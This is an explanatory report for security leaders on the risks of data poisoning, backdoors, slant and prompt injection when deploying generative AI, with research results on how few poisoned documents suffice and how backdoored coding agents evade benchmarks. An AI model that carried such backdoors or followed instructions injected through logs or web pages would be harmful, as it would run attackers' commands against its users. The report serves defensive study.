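# Adopting generative AI in enterprise and national-security work when its training data cannot be trusted

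## What security teams are deciding, and how generative models are trained

Generative AI models produce text, code or images after learning patterns from a very large number of examples. Companies and government agencies use them to sort security alerts, translate and summarise documents, write software and prepare papers that managers and officials act on. In many organisations, the head of security decides which of these tasks a model may do and under what conditions. They usually know who made the model, what it costs and how it scored on published tests, but rarely what data it was trained on or whether anyone tampered with that data.

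More of these decisions now fall to security staff. The SANS Institute (2026), which trains them, surveyed 536 practitioners and found that 76% hold a governance role for AI across their organisation, while more than half reported no formal audit framework to support it. Google, Microsoft and other technology companies sponsor the survey, though reporting a shortage of audits would not obviously help them sell products. In the same survey, 63% reported significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats, up from 45% a year earlier.

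The pressure to go ahead is still strong. CIA Director John Ratcliffe has argued that his agency cannot wait for a risk-free approach because none exists, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*. *Securing Intelligence* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2025) described the security chief's choice as either fielding systems that attackers can break sooner than defenders can secure them, or holding off until the defences catch up. For most purposes that choice is too stark, because an organisation can allow a model to do some tasks and not others. A model that is good enough to draft a shift report, for example, may not be good enough to close an alert.

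Surveys of AI adoption measure different things and give very different figures. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that 77% of organisations use AI for cybersecurity, mainly to detect phishing and intrusions, where older, non-generative machine learning is also common. Roughly a third of the organisations had no process for checking the security of an AI tool before deploying it. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that in June 2026, 35% of UK businesses with ten or more employees used some form of AI, and 18% used large language models, the generative models that work with text.

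### Two invented organisations

Two invented cases illustrate the decision. The first is a company with a security operations team, the group that watches its computers and networks for signs of intrusion. The team's monitoring software raises more alerts than its analysts can read. This problem is common. Fuchs (2026), writing for SANS, reports that large enterprises get 3,000 or more alerts a day, and that in many organisations nearly half of alerts go uninvestigated. The company wants to triage its alerts with a *hosted model*, which runs on the supplier's computers and is reached over a network. The model would read each alert together with the surrounding logs, rank it and explain the ranking. Later the team might let the model close low-ranked alerts by itself. It would then be an *agent*, a model that takes actions, such as running commands or sending messages, as well as producing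 text.

The other case is an intelligence unit that follows a region whose languages few of its analysts can read. It wants a model to summarise foreign-language newspapers, official statements and accounts from its own contacts. Because the material is sensitive, the unit would use a closed network to run an *open-weight model*, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Real agencies say little about such work. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* concludes that British intelligence agencies probably use AI for summarising and translating, but the campaign group inferred this from limited public information and from practice in other countries.

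The two organisations face different opponents and get different feedback. The company mostly faces criminals, who want the alerts about their intrusions ranked low. The unit faces foreign states, some of which run much of the press it reads. If the company's model ranks an intrusion too low, the company will often find out later, when files go missing or a ransom note arrives. The unit may never find out that a summary left out the one important sentence, especially if nobody on the desk can read the original. Both organisations are exposed to *automation bias*, people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when other evidence should make them doubt it.

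### Who controls the data at each stage

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its catalogue of attacks on AI that language models are trained in stages, often by different organisations. *Pretraining* comes first and is by far the largest stage. The model receives a stretch of text, predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) and compares its prediction with the actual token. It then adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the right token slightly more likely next time. NIST cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens of training text. Developers scrape a wide range of public websites to collect that much. Whatever the model can state about a Windows log file or a Chinese party congress comes largely from regularities in that text, since nobody enters facts or opinions separately.

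A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In *post-training*, the developer turns it into an assistant or an agent. Developers still broadly follow the recipe OpenAI used for InstructGPT, an early assistant. People wrote ideal answers to sample requests, and OpenAI trained the model on them. People also compared answers and marked which they preferred. OpenAI trained a separate model to predict these preferences, then used its scores to train the assistant to give answers that people would rate highly. Post-training datasets are much smaller than the web scrape, and developers may gather them from many contributors.

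The organisation that will use a model can train it further on a smaller dataset of its own, which is called *fine-tuning*. The company might fine-tune on three years of old alerts and its analysts' verdicts on them, including the wrong ones. Third parties also fine-tune models and pass them on, so a buyer may receive a model that several parties have trained.

In *retrieval*, software fetches documents that seem relevant to a question and gives them to the model to use in its answer. This happens while the model is in use and does not change its parameters. The documents would be earlier tickets and bulletins about new attacks for the company, and past reporting on the same minister or port for the unit.

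| Stage | Material | Who controls it | What the buyer can usually inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Trillions of tokens, mostly from the web | The developer selects it; countless website owners write it | Very little |
| Post-training | Sample answers, human ratings | The developer and its contributors | Very little |
| Fine-tuning | A smaller, specialised dataset | The buyer, or a third party that adapted the model | All of it, if the buyer did the work |
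| Retrieval | Documents fetched for each question | The buyer chooses the sources; outsiders write many of them | Each document |

The buyer has the least visibility into the training stage that supplies most of the model's knowledge. It also has less control over the later stages than it appears to. An intruder on the company's network writes part of its logs, because the logs record file names, account names and email subjects. The unit's reports always come from other people.

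### Error, slant, poisoning and injection

People often run together four different problems when they say that a model is unreliable or compromised.

*Ordinary error* occurs without anyone trying to cause it. In October 2025 West Midlands Police in England gave a local safety group a written report on a coming football match involving the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. The report said the club had last played in the United Kingdom against West Ham United in November 2023, but that match never took place. In *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, a letter from the chief inspector of constabulary to the Home Secretary, Cooke (2026) says that one interviewee traced the statement to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, although the chief constable had told inspectors that the force used no AI in preparing the report. The group had already decided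 on a ban on visiting fans eight days earlier, so the invented match did not cause it. But the group's chair had intended to use the written report to reconsider the ban, and Cooke found that the force had not properly validated all of its material.

*Slant* is a general tilt in a model's answers towards certain claims or interests, which appears without any special input. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that commercial models answered questions about China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. Nine human raters, judging blind, found the Chinese-language answer more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons, according to the article's companion page.

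To see whether training data could produce such a tilt, the team continued pretraining Llama 2, a small open-weight model, on news articles that the Chinese government had scripted. After 6,400 articles, its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Training on other Chinese-language text had a similar but weaker effect, so some of the gap between the languages probably doesn't come from government scripts. The commercial audits used models from 2023 and 2024, but the gap remained when the team repeated the audits on current models.

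This matters a lot to the intelligence unit, perhaps most in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which collected 118 million state-media articles, estimates that state media make up as much as 17.8% of Uyghur web data.

*Data poisoning* means deliberately adding or altering training data to change how a model behaves. NIST describes a case at VirusTotal, a service that classifies suspicious files. Attackers submitted files that resembled a particular family of ransomware but were not identical to it, so that the service would misclassify the family. However, VirusTotal's classifier was not a language model, and it kept learning from new submissions, which made it easier for attackers to influence. NIST considers poisoning difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over the training.

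The attacker may try to give a language model a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a certain input, the *trigger*, is present. One of NIST's examples is a model that summarises wrongly whenever a request contains a particular word or phrase. For the intelligence unit, the phrase could be the name of a missile. Researchers measure a backdoor by its *attack success rate*, the share of triggered tests in which the planted behaviour appears. This rate means little without the number of attempts allowed in each test, because a backdoor that works once in ten tries is weak if the attacker gets a single try but serious if the attacker gets fifty.

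*Prompt injection* targets a model while it is working, rather than during training. The attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, an email or a log entry. According to NIST, this works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so it cannot reliably tell the user's request from an instruction hidden in a document. An intruder on the company's network could name a file with an instruction to rank the alert as harmless. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that OpenAI's web browser, ChatGPT Atlas, showed the same weakness as soon as it launched in October 2025, and OpenAI acknowledged that the problem remained unsolved.

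### Unknown origin and deliberate manipulation

*Untrusted data* is data whose origin or integrity the user cannot check, whether or not anyone has tampered with it. Poisoned data is untrusted data that someone has deliberately manipulated. Most of a web scrape is untrusted, and most of it is presumably harmless material such as old forum threads, recipes and product manuals, but a buyer cannot take that for granted. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from US and allied agencies, warns against assuming that web-scale datasets are clean.

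The two differ in intent, which is hard to infer from a text. Governments, for example, script state media articles to persuade human readers. Waight and colleagues note that these articles affect models much as data poisoning does, without anyone having to target a model, and they believe that the influence has so far been unintentional. They also warn that states now have a reason to influence models on purpose. Articles written for that purpose could look exactly like the earlier ones.

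A buyer usually cannot tell which kind of data it has, in part because it rarely has access to the data. The exact make-up of the training data for widely used commercial models is unknown outside the companies that built them, and developers of open-weight models usually publish the parameters without the data. The buyer therefore lacks *data provenance*, a record of where data came from, who handled it and how it was changed.

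Access to the training data would not be enough to establish whether it can be trusted. One person reading at an ordinary speed, without sleep, would need about 60,000 years to get through 11 trillion tokens, and an attacker may need to plant only about 250 documents, according to research cited by the Council on Foreign Relations. A list of source websites would be of limited help. When Waight and colleagues searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset, they matched 3.1 million documents, 1.64% of the total, to state-coordinated media. Only 12% of those came from a known government or news site. The rest had spread to other sites, whose addresses did not reveal the text's origin.

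An analyst cannot tell the cause from the model's behaviour either. Suppose the intelligence unit's model summarises a provincial newspaper report and leaves out a sentence about troops arriving at a port. The model may simply have missed it, or it may have learned from years of official press that such movements are too routine to mention. Someone may have planted a backdoor that responds to the port's name, or the newspaper's web page may contain a hidden line telling AI systems to skip the paragraph. The analyst would see the same summary in all four cases. A second reading by a linguist would correct a slip, and removing the hidden line would end the injection, but a backdoor or a slant would still be in the model for the next report.

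## How untrusted and manipulated data gets into a model

A model's behaviour rarely reveals its cause, so a defender has to start by asking who could have put text into the training data. Some routes are open to anyone with a web browser, while others require a job at the supplier or write access to the buyer's own records. An attacker who uses an open route usually has less control over what reaches the model.

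### Open web pages

Early research on web poisoning studied sources that many developers openly used. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2024) identified two weak points. The first is that some public datasets are lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the content separately. If a listed domain has expired, a stranger can buy it and change what later developers download. The second is Wikipedia, which anyone can edit and many developers train on. However, Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large public training dataset, and the paper did not follow planted text through the filters that developers apply before training.

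Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) addressed both gaps in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They studied the comment sections of ordinary websites, where outsiders can add text to pages they do not own. To avoid harming real sites, they worked on stored copies of web pages. They replaced the existing comments with their own texts, which averaged about 37 words, and ran the copies through filtering tools from Dolma 3.

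A planted comment must pass three stages to reach the training data, so the chance of inclusion is a product of three probabilities, each conditional on the stage before:

*P*(included) = *P*(page accepts outside text) × *P*(crawler captures the text) × *P*(filters keep the text)

For the first probability, Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. Common Crawl is a public archive of the web that supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3. The second is the probability that a comment survives the conversion of a web page into plain text, which strips out menus and other clutter, and 71.9% of the planted comments did. The filters then kept about 5.5% of the pages. Simple rules on length, repetition and symbols kept 28.8%, a check for English kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of what remained.

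The chance of inclusion is therefore 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. As few as 250 documents may be enough for a backdoor. For that many to survive, an attacker would have to try 250 ÷ 0.0013 pages, or roughly 190,000.

Most of those attempts would fail because the page has no comment section, and only about 6,300 comments would appear. The estimate also assumes that the attacker can post on every page with comments, but in a separate count, only 23% of such pages accepted posts without an account. If the attacker could use only those pages, the number of attempts would rise to about 820,000. Graf and colleagues consider anything between 100,000 and a million pages feasible with automated posting.

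Other assumptions probably make the estimate overstate how much an attacker could poison. It counts a whole page as poisoned if the page contains one short comment, and some sites block automated posts in ways that a stored copy does not show. The estimate also uses a single set of filters, and commercial developers may crawl and filter differently.

The filters did not single out the planted text, since real comments survived only slightly more often, at 7.2%. Some developers also have a model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. A planted opinion survived this rewriting in 65.3% of documents, but a planted trigger survived in only 6.7%. Rewriting may therefore protect a model much better against some backdoors than against slant.

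Advertisements failed as a route, although advertisers can also put text on other people's pages. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. Most slots were empty because the advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's code. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most advertisements appeared inside sealed frames that the text extraction could not read, and the little text outside the frames did not come from advertisers.

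### What the planted comments did to small models

Graf and colleagues tested whether such text would change a model by training models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters from scratch. They added short texts that promoted one rival over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. These texts made up between 0.001% and 0.1% of the training tokens. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the promoted rival than to the same answer with the names swapped. A model that favoured neither rival would score about 50%.

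The largest model scored 52.5% without poison, 63.7% at the lowest dose of one token in 100,000, and 71.5% at the highest dose. Graf and colleagues then applied instruction tuning, the part of post-training in which a model learns from sample answers, using clean data, and most of the shift disappeared. After this tuning, the largest model scored 54.0% at the highest dose, against 51.3% for the clean model. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect at that dose, while the two largest kept less than 15%.

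Commercial assistants are far larger and receive much more post-training, so they might lose most of a mild preference planted in this way. Backdoors may be more durable. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted one through pretraining data alone, and it survived clean post-training. The attack success rate rose with model size and reached 92.7% at 4 billion parameters, counting a test as a success if any of 32 attempts worked. However, they put their documents straight into the training set, so the experiment does not show that the same text would survive crawling and filtering.

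### State propaganda and the Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to influence AI through the open web is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that mostly republish content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on developing a multilingual model, reports that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024.

Two organisations have argued that these articles are meant for machines. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned in February 2025 that the network appeared to target chatbots rather than people, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, then tested ten leading chatbots on false claims the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers.

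Other researchers found much less disinformation in chatbots' answers. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern with 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked narratives. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, according to an article from UTS (2025), an Australian university. The article also describes an informal test of two of NewsGuard's prompts, in which ChatGPT and Copilot described the claims in both as false and linked to fact-checkers.

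The prompts may explain part of the difference. NewsGuard asked about claims that the network was already spreading, and reliable outlets may have published little about some of them. Alyukov and colleagues argue that chatbots refer to Kremlin-linked sites mainly when a subject has little reliable coverage, a gap called a *data void*. Both tests were small, and neither measures how often ordinary users receive these answers.

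The effect in these tests most likely came through live search, because a chatbot that cites a news page has usually fetched it while answering. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) refers to training data in its headline, but the NewsGuard passage it quotes is about chatbots' "retrieved data". None of these tests compared a model trained on the network's articles with one trained without them. Waight and colleagues made that kind of comparison for Chinese state media and found a shift, so Russian material could plausibly affect models through training, but that effect is unmeasured.

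Propaganda is also hard to filter out of training data. The developers of TildeOpen removed websites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, and filtered other Russian-language text by topic. Like Chinese state media, Russian propaganda spreads beyond the sites on any blocklist. In *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders labelled 2,183 search results in nine languages. A blocklist missed most of the documents supporting Russian propaganda narratives, many of which were on mainstream sites. The best language model tested scored 0.73 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed propaganda and false alarms. Smaller models often mistook articles about a narrative for articles endorsing it, so filtering with them could also remove the independent reporting an intelligence unit needs.

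### Public datasets

A developer who downloads a ready-made dataset relies on whoever compiled it and on everyone who contributed to it. An attacker must either get altered examples accepted into an existing dataset or publish a new one that others want to use. This takes more effort than posting a comment, but the attacker can shape each example, and the examples may not have to pass through a web filter.

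Checking only the training examples about a sensitive task can miss an attack on that task, because altered examples about other tasks can also change how the model performs it. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) describes an experiment that altered 200 of 20,000 examples from a public collection of programming problems with worked reasoning. The researchers deliberately chose no examples about web scraping (using a program to collect data from websites). When they later asked the trained model for web-scraping code, the attack succeeded in 98% of cases, and the code requested a fake software package in place of the real one.

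### Data written by other models

In *subliminal learning*, a model picks up traits from another model's output even though the output looks harmless. Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a liking for owls, and had it write number sequences. They filtered out any reference to the trait and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student acquired the trait. Harmful tendencies passed between models in the same way, and traits also passed through code and written reasoning.

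The effect did not appear when teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests that it depends on their parameters. If the student starts from the same parameters as the teacher, training it to imitate the teacher's output on any subject also moves its parameters towards the teacher's, and so it acquires the teacher's trait.

Neither a filter for suspicious content nor a human reviewer can catch such a trait, because no word or claim in the text expresses it. It is more useful to check which model wrote the data and whether that model shares a base with the one being trained. The two may share a base when a supplier uses one version of its model to write training data for the next, or when a company fine-tunes an open-weight model on answers from someone else's adaptation of it. Training on the output of an unrelated model carries less of this risk, though its answers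 can still contain ordinary errors and slant.

### Shared models and post-training data

Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model and publish the result, known as a *checkpoint*, on a public site such as Hugging Face. A malicious publisher controls all the fine-tuning data. If the model runs as an agent, a backdoor can affect its actions as well as its text. Microsoft researchers warned in November 2026 that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make coding agents run an attacker's commands on the user's machine (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, *Trained to betray*).

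Three of the same researchers took part in a detailed study with Northeastern University. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned two small open-weight models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, on about 2,400 clean records of programming work plus poisoned ones. The poisoned records were meant to teach the models to delete the user's files, leak the user's commands or let an outsider connect to the computer when the trigger appeared in material the agent was reading. The attack's success depended heavily on the amount of poisoned data. The results come from single runs, with one attempt each.

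| Poisoned records as a share of clean ones | Success on tasks like those in training | Success in unfamiliar software projects |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | Some, depending on the model and dose | None |
| 25% | 86–100% | 33–63% |
| 50% | 86–100% | 84–95% |

The tests at 10% or less covered only the leaking of commands, but the pattern suggests that an attacker who slips a few records into somebody else's dataset would struggle to build a backdoor of this kind that works widely. An attacker who trains and publishes the whole model, however, can use as much poisoned data as they like.

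Fine-tuning on poisoned data made the models worse at ordinary programming, which might have warned a buyer. Syros and colleagues then briefly trained them further on clean tasks. On one of two programming tests, the smaller model's score rose from 24.1% to 35.6%, above the original model's 31.0%, and the attack success rate reached 96.2%. The comparison favours the poisoned model because the original did not receive the extra training, but a buyer comparing published scores could still have preferred the poisoned version. The larger model's average scores stayed below those of its original.

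The backdoor also worked, though less reliably, in agent software not used in its training. Syros and colleagues built another version that responded only inside one agent program. Its success rate fell to zero in a different program, so a buyer who tested the model in one program and used it in another could have missed the backdoor.

An attacker can tamper with a model checkpoint without poisoning its training data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how changing fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up a model, can turn it into an agent that runs an attacker's command. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, notes that these edits require no retraining. Even a perfect record of the training data would therefore not reveal them, although Microsoft found that leading AI agents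 can detect them. The small files that accompany a model also need checking. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) changed what users saw by altering only those files.

### A supplier's staff

People who work on a model can manipulate it more directly than outsiders can, because they choose the data sources, set the filters, write or approve sample answers and decide which checkpoint to release. An example planted in post-training data does not have to be collected by a web crawler, and it makes up a larger share of the data because the dataset is smaller. Contractors who write and rate answers may also have this kind of access, as may anyone who has stolen an employee's login.

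Research on the other routes often assumes that this group is honest. Hu and colleagues, for example, assume that developers curate their post-training data privately and that this data is usually safe. The assumption is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of web data, but a buyer has no independent evidence that it is true.

At least one insider has sabotaged a model's training. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a model in a research project. It said its commercial models were unaffected. The intern disrupted the training rather than planting a hidden behaviour in the model, which would have been much harder to notice.

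### An organisation's own fine-tuning data

An attacker usually needs some access to an organisation to change its fine-tuning data, but a little can be enough. At the invented company, an intruder already writes part of the logs, but would need access to the ticket system to change an analyst's verdict on an old alert. The intelligence unit has a similar problem if it trains on past reporting, because a foreign state may have fed false accounts to the unit's contacts years earlier.

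Training data can cause harm without an attacker. If analysts once dismissed an intrusion as routine maintenance, fine-tuning on their verdict teaches the model to dismiss similar activity. Fine-tuning can also weaken the supplier's safety training. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites research in which a small number of hostile examples bypassed this training, and other work in which even harmless examples weakened it. An organisation should therefore repeat its safety tests after each round of fine-tuning, even on data it trusts.

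Syros and colleagues found that backdoors planted with few poisoned records failed in unfamiliar projects but sometimes worked on tasks that resembled the training data. That is less reassuring here than it would be for a public dataset, because the company's future alerts will look very much like the old alerts in its fine-tuning set.

### Which routes attackers have used

Publicly reported attacks on AI suppliers have mostly hit ordinary software. *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that two November 2026 releases of Microsoft's software for building agents contained code that stole login credentials. In June of that year, Microsoft had disabled more than 70 of its code repositories after hackers compromised them with malware. *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* (Fadilpašić, 2026) attributed the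 attack to credentials that had not been changed after an earlier compromise. Neither attack is known to have touched training data. Stealing a password this way is quicker and more certain than poisoning a model, which is probably part of why most reported attacks have hit ordinary software. An attacker with the same kind of access could still alter a dataset.

The clearest real cases of manipulated training involve systems that learned from the public while in use, such as VirusTotal's file classifier and Microsoft's chatbot Tay. Hostile users drove Tay to post offensive messages in 2016. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) reports that Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a protest movement that now publishes bad data to make future models less useful. The movement's effect on any model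 is unknown.

| Route | What an attacker needs | Real cases |
|---|---|---|
| Open web pages | The ability to post or publish | Suspected and declared attempts, with no measured effect through training |
| Public datasets | A contribution that others accept, or control of a listed source | None publicly confirmed; experiments only |
| Shared checkpoints and post-training data | A published model or dataset that others adopt | No publicly confirmed backdoor planted through training; experiments only |
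| A supplier's staff | A job, a contract or a stolen login | Sabotaged training at ByteDance; no publicly confirmed data poisoning |
| An organisation's own training data | Influence over its records or user input | VirusTotal and Tay, neither of them a fine-tuned modern language model |

The lack of confirmed cases in the middle of the table is weak evidence that none has occurred, because few buyers would notice a dormant backdoor. Stolen credentials, by contrast, tend to be discovered when someone uses them.

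## What poisoned data does to a model, and how little is needed

A poisoned document that gets past a developer's filters joins billions of harmless ones. Whether they outweigh it depends largely on how much of the harmless text covers the same subject.

### Why a few documents can matter

Suppose a trigger appears in *p* poisoned documents, each time followed by the planted behaviour, and in *c* clean documents, followed by something else. A model that simply reproduced these frequencies would show the planted behaviour with this probability:

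*P*(behaviour | trigger) = *p* / (*p* + *c*)

The total number of documents does not appear in the formula. If the trigger is a string of characters that nobody else uses, *c* is zero and the probability is 1, whether the dataset holds a thousand other documents or a billion. If the planted text is about a widely discussed topic, such as vaccine safety, *c* is large and the attacker has to compete with everyone else who writes about it.

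Real models use the same parameters for all text rather than keeping a table of frequencies. They therefore need a certain number of poisoned examples to learn the link, and later training on unrelated text can weaken it. Only experiments can show how many examples a model needs and how quickly the link fades.

### The 250-document result

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest public experiment on how many poisoned examples an attack needs. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI developer Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. These were meant to teach the model a harmless behaviour, which was to write gibberish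 after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

The team gave each model 300 text excerpts with and without the trigger and measured the perplexity, or unpredictability, of its continuations. A rise of 50 points meant visibly degraded text. The backdoor did not work reliably at any model size with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked at every size and raised perplexity by more than 200 points. The largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens.

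Souly and colleagues then tried other behaviours. They continued pretraining an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The poisoned share of the data ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but success depended on how many poisoned examples the model saw. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

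The invented company therefore could not count on diluting a poisoned set of old alerts by adding more clean ones. Syros and colleagues found that backdoors in coding agents needed a high proportion of poisoned records, but the number of poisoned records could also explain their results. They always used about 2,400 clean records and added poisoned ones as a percentage of that number, so raising the percentage from 10% to 50% also raised the number of poisoned records from about 240 to 1,200.

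### Why a fixed number changes the risk

Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. The poisoned documents in the gibberish experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. At that length, 0.1% of 260 billion tokens is about 155,000 documents, and 0.1% of the 11 trillion tokens in NIST's example is about 6.5 million. At the inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for web comments, an attacker would need about 5 billion attempts to get 6.5 million documents into the data, compared with 190,000 attempts for 250 documents.

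If attackers need a fixed number of poisoned documents, a larger training set makes their work easier, because a developer who collects more of the web gives them more places to post. A larger set would protect the model if attackers instead needed to poison a fixed share of the data.

The estimate of 190,000 attempts may still be too low. The comments that Graf and colleagues planted averaged 37 words, so 250 of them would contain about 3% as much text as 250 of the longer documents. Neither team tested whether such short texts would create this backdoor.

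Anthropic argues that the result helps defenders more than attackers. In its view, an attacker's main difficulty is getting any text into the training data, and someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could just make that page longer. The attacker also has to commit to the poisoned text before the defender can inspect the data and the finished model. This mostly helps the developer, since a buyer rarely sees the data.

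### Hidden commands in agents

Writing gibberish is a very simple behaviour, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the 250-document result does not prove that the same number could make a frontier model steal data. Hu and colleagues tested something closer to a real attack. They pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, then used clean data to turn each one into an agent that writes commands for a computer to run. The poison was meant to make the agent download and run a program from an attacker's server when the trigger appeared.

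They used two triggers. One was a string of unusual characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name. Someone at that company might type such a path during ordinary work, so the attacker would have nothing more to do after the poisoning.

| Model size (parameters) | File path, within 32 attempts | File path, per attempt | Rare string, within 32 attempts | Rare string, per attempt |
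|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

These figures are averages of three training runs, measured after all post-training. The runs differed a lot. For the middle-sized model, the success rate with the file path within 32 attempts ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

Hu and colleagues count an attack as successful if it works within 32 attempts, because a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times. That is reasonable when the trigger is a file path that staff type every day, but the success rate per attempt is more relevant when an intruder needs one particular alert ranked low.

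Repeated attempts at the same request are also far from independent. In one run with the largest model, the rare string worked on 4.0% of single attempts. If attempts were independent, about 73% of prompts would have produced at least one success in 32 tries, but only 20% did. The backdoor worked repeatedly on some requests and almost never on others, so an attacker gains less from repeating a request than one might infer from the 32-attempt measure.

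With the file path, the largest model had learned a general pattern. Before the last stages of post-training, it responded to 92.0% of prompts containing paths absent from the poisoned documents, and to 92.2% of prompts containing paths found in them.

### No visible loss of ability

The poisoned models were about as capable as clean ones. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on a set of general benchmarks, and the clean model averaged 58.3%. After post-training, the poisoned models got the first token of a command right 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean model. They got the whole command exactly right 11.5% of the time, compared with 11.9% for the clean model.

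The backdoored models also showed almost no sign of the backdoor when the trigger was absent. After post-training, they never produced the attacker's command on a standard set of command-writing tasks. On versions of the test prompts without the trigger, they produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts. A buyer who compared benchmark scores or tried the agent on ordinary work for a week would probably not have noticed the backdoor.

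### How post-training brought the behaviour out

Post-training did not remove the backdoor from these agents, and at first it made the backdoor stronger. With the file path as trigger, the backdoor's average success rate within 32 attempts on the largest model rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after the first stage of post-training, which used clean sample answers. Hu and colleagues attribute the increase to the conversation format, which a model learns only in post-training and needs before it can reliably act on the planted link.

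The form of the poisoned text mattered a great deal. Documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, like a technical manual, led to the 92.7% success rate in the largest model, while documents that imitated conversations with an agent led to only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that the models learned something like a fact from the prose, and kept it because later training in computer use did not contradict it. Developers therefore can't rely on filters that look for fake conversations.

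### Smaller amounts of poison

The 0.1% dose amounts to roughly 500,000 short documents, far more than 250. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller doses, in single runs. In the largest model, with 2,500 documents, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts within 32 attempts, or on 0.07% of individual attempts. With 50,000 documents it worked on 0.8% of prompts, so chance differences between runs were probably larger than any effect of the dose. With 250 documents, the attack failed completely in all five runs, which covered all three model sizes.

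These documents were about 200 tokens each, much shorter than those in the gibberish experiment, so 2,500 of them contain slightly more text than the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used. A similar amount of poison produced gibberish reliably but a harmful command only rarely, although the gibberish models had no post-training. The figure of 250 applies to one simple behaviour, and an organisation should not treat it as the number of documents needed for backdoors in general.

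It is also unclear whether hidden commands need a fixed number of poisoned documents. With 50,000 of them, the success rate was 0.6% in the small model, 20.8% in the middle-sized model and 0.8% in the large model, each trained with a different amount of clean data. No pattern is visible with only one run per model.

### False knowledge without a trigger

Poisoned data can also teach a model false facts, which it then repeats to anyone who asks. Alber and colleagues studied this in medicine. Their work appeared in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, according to NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team is based. They chose 60 topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. The Pile, a public training dataset, contained more than 14 million references to them.

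As TechSpot describes the experiment, the team had GPT-3.5 write convincing false articles and used them to replace 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text in a field. Models trained on the altered dataset gave more false answers about the targeted topics. They also produced more harmful content about medical subjects the team had not targeted.

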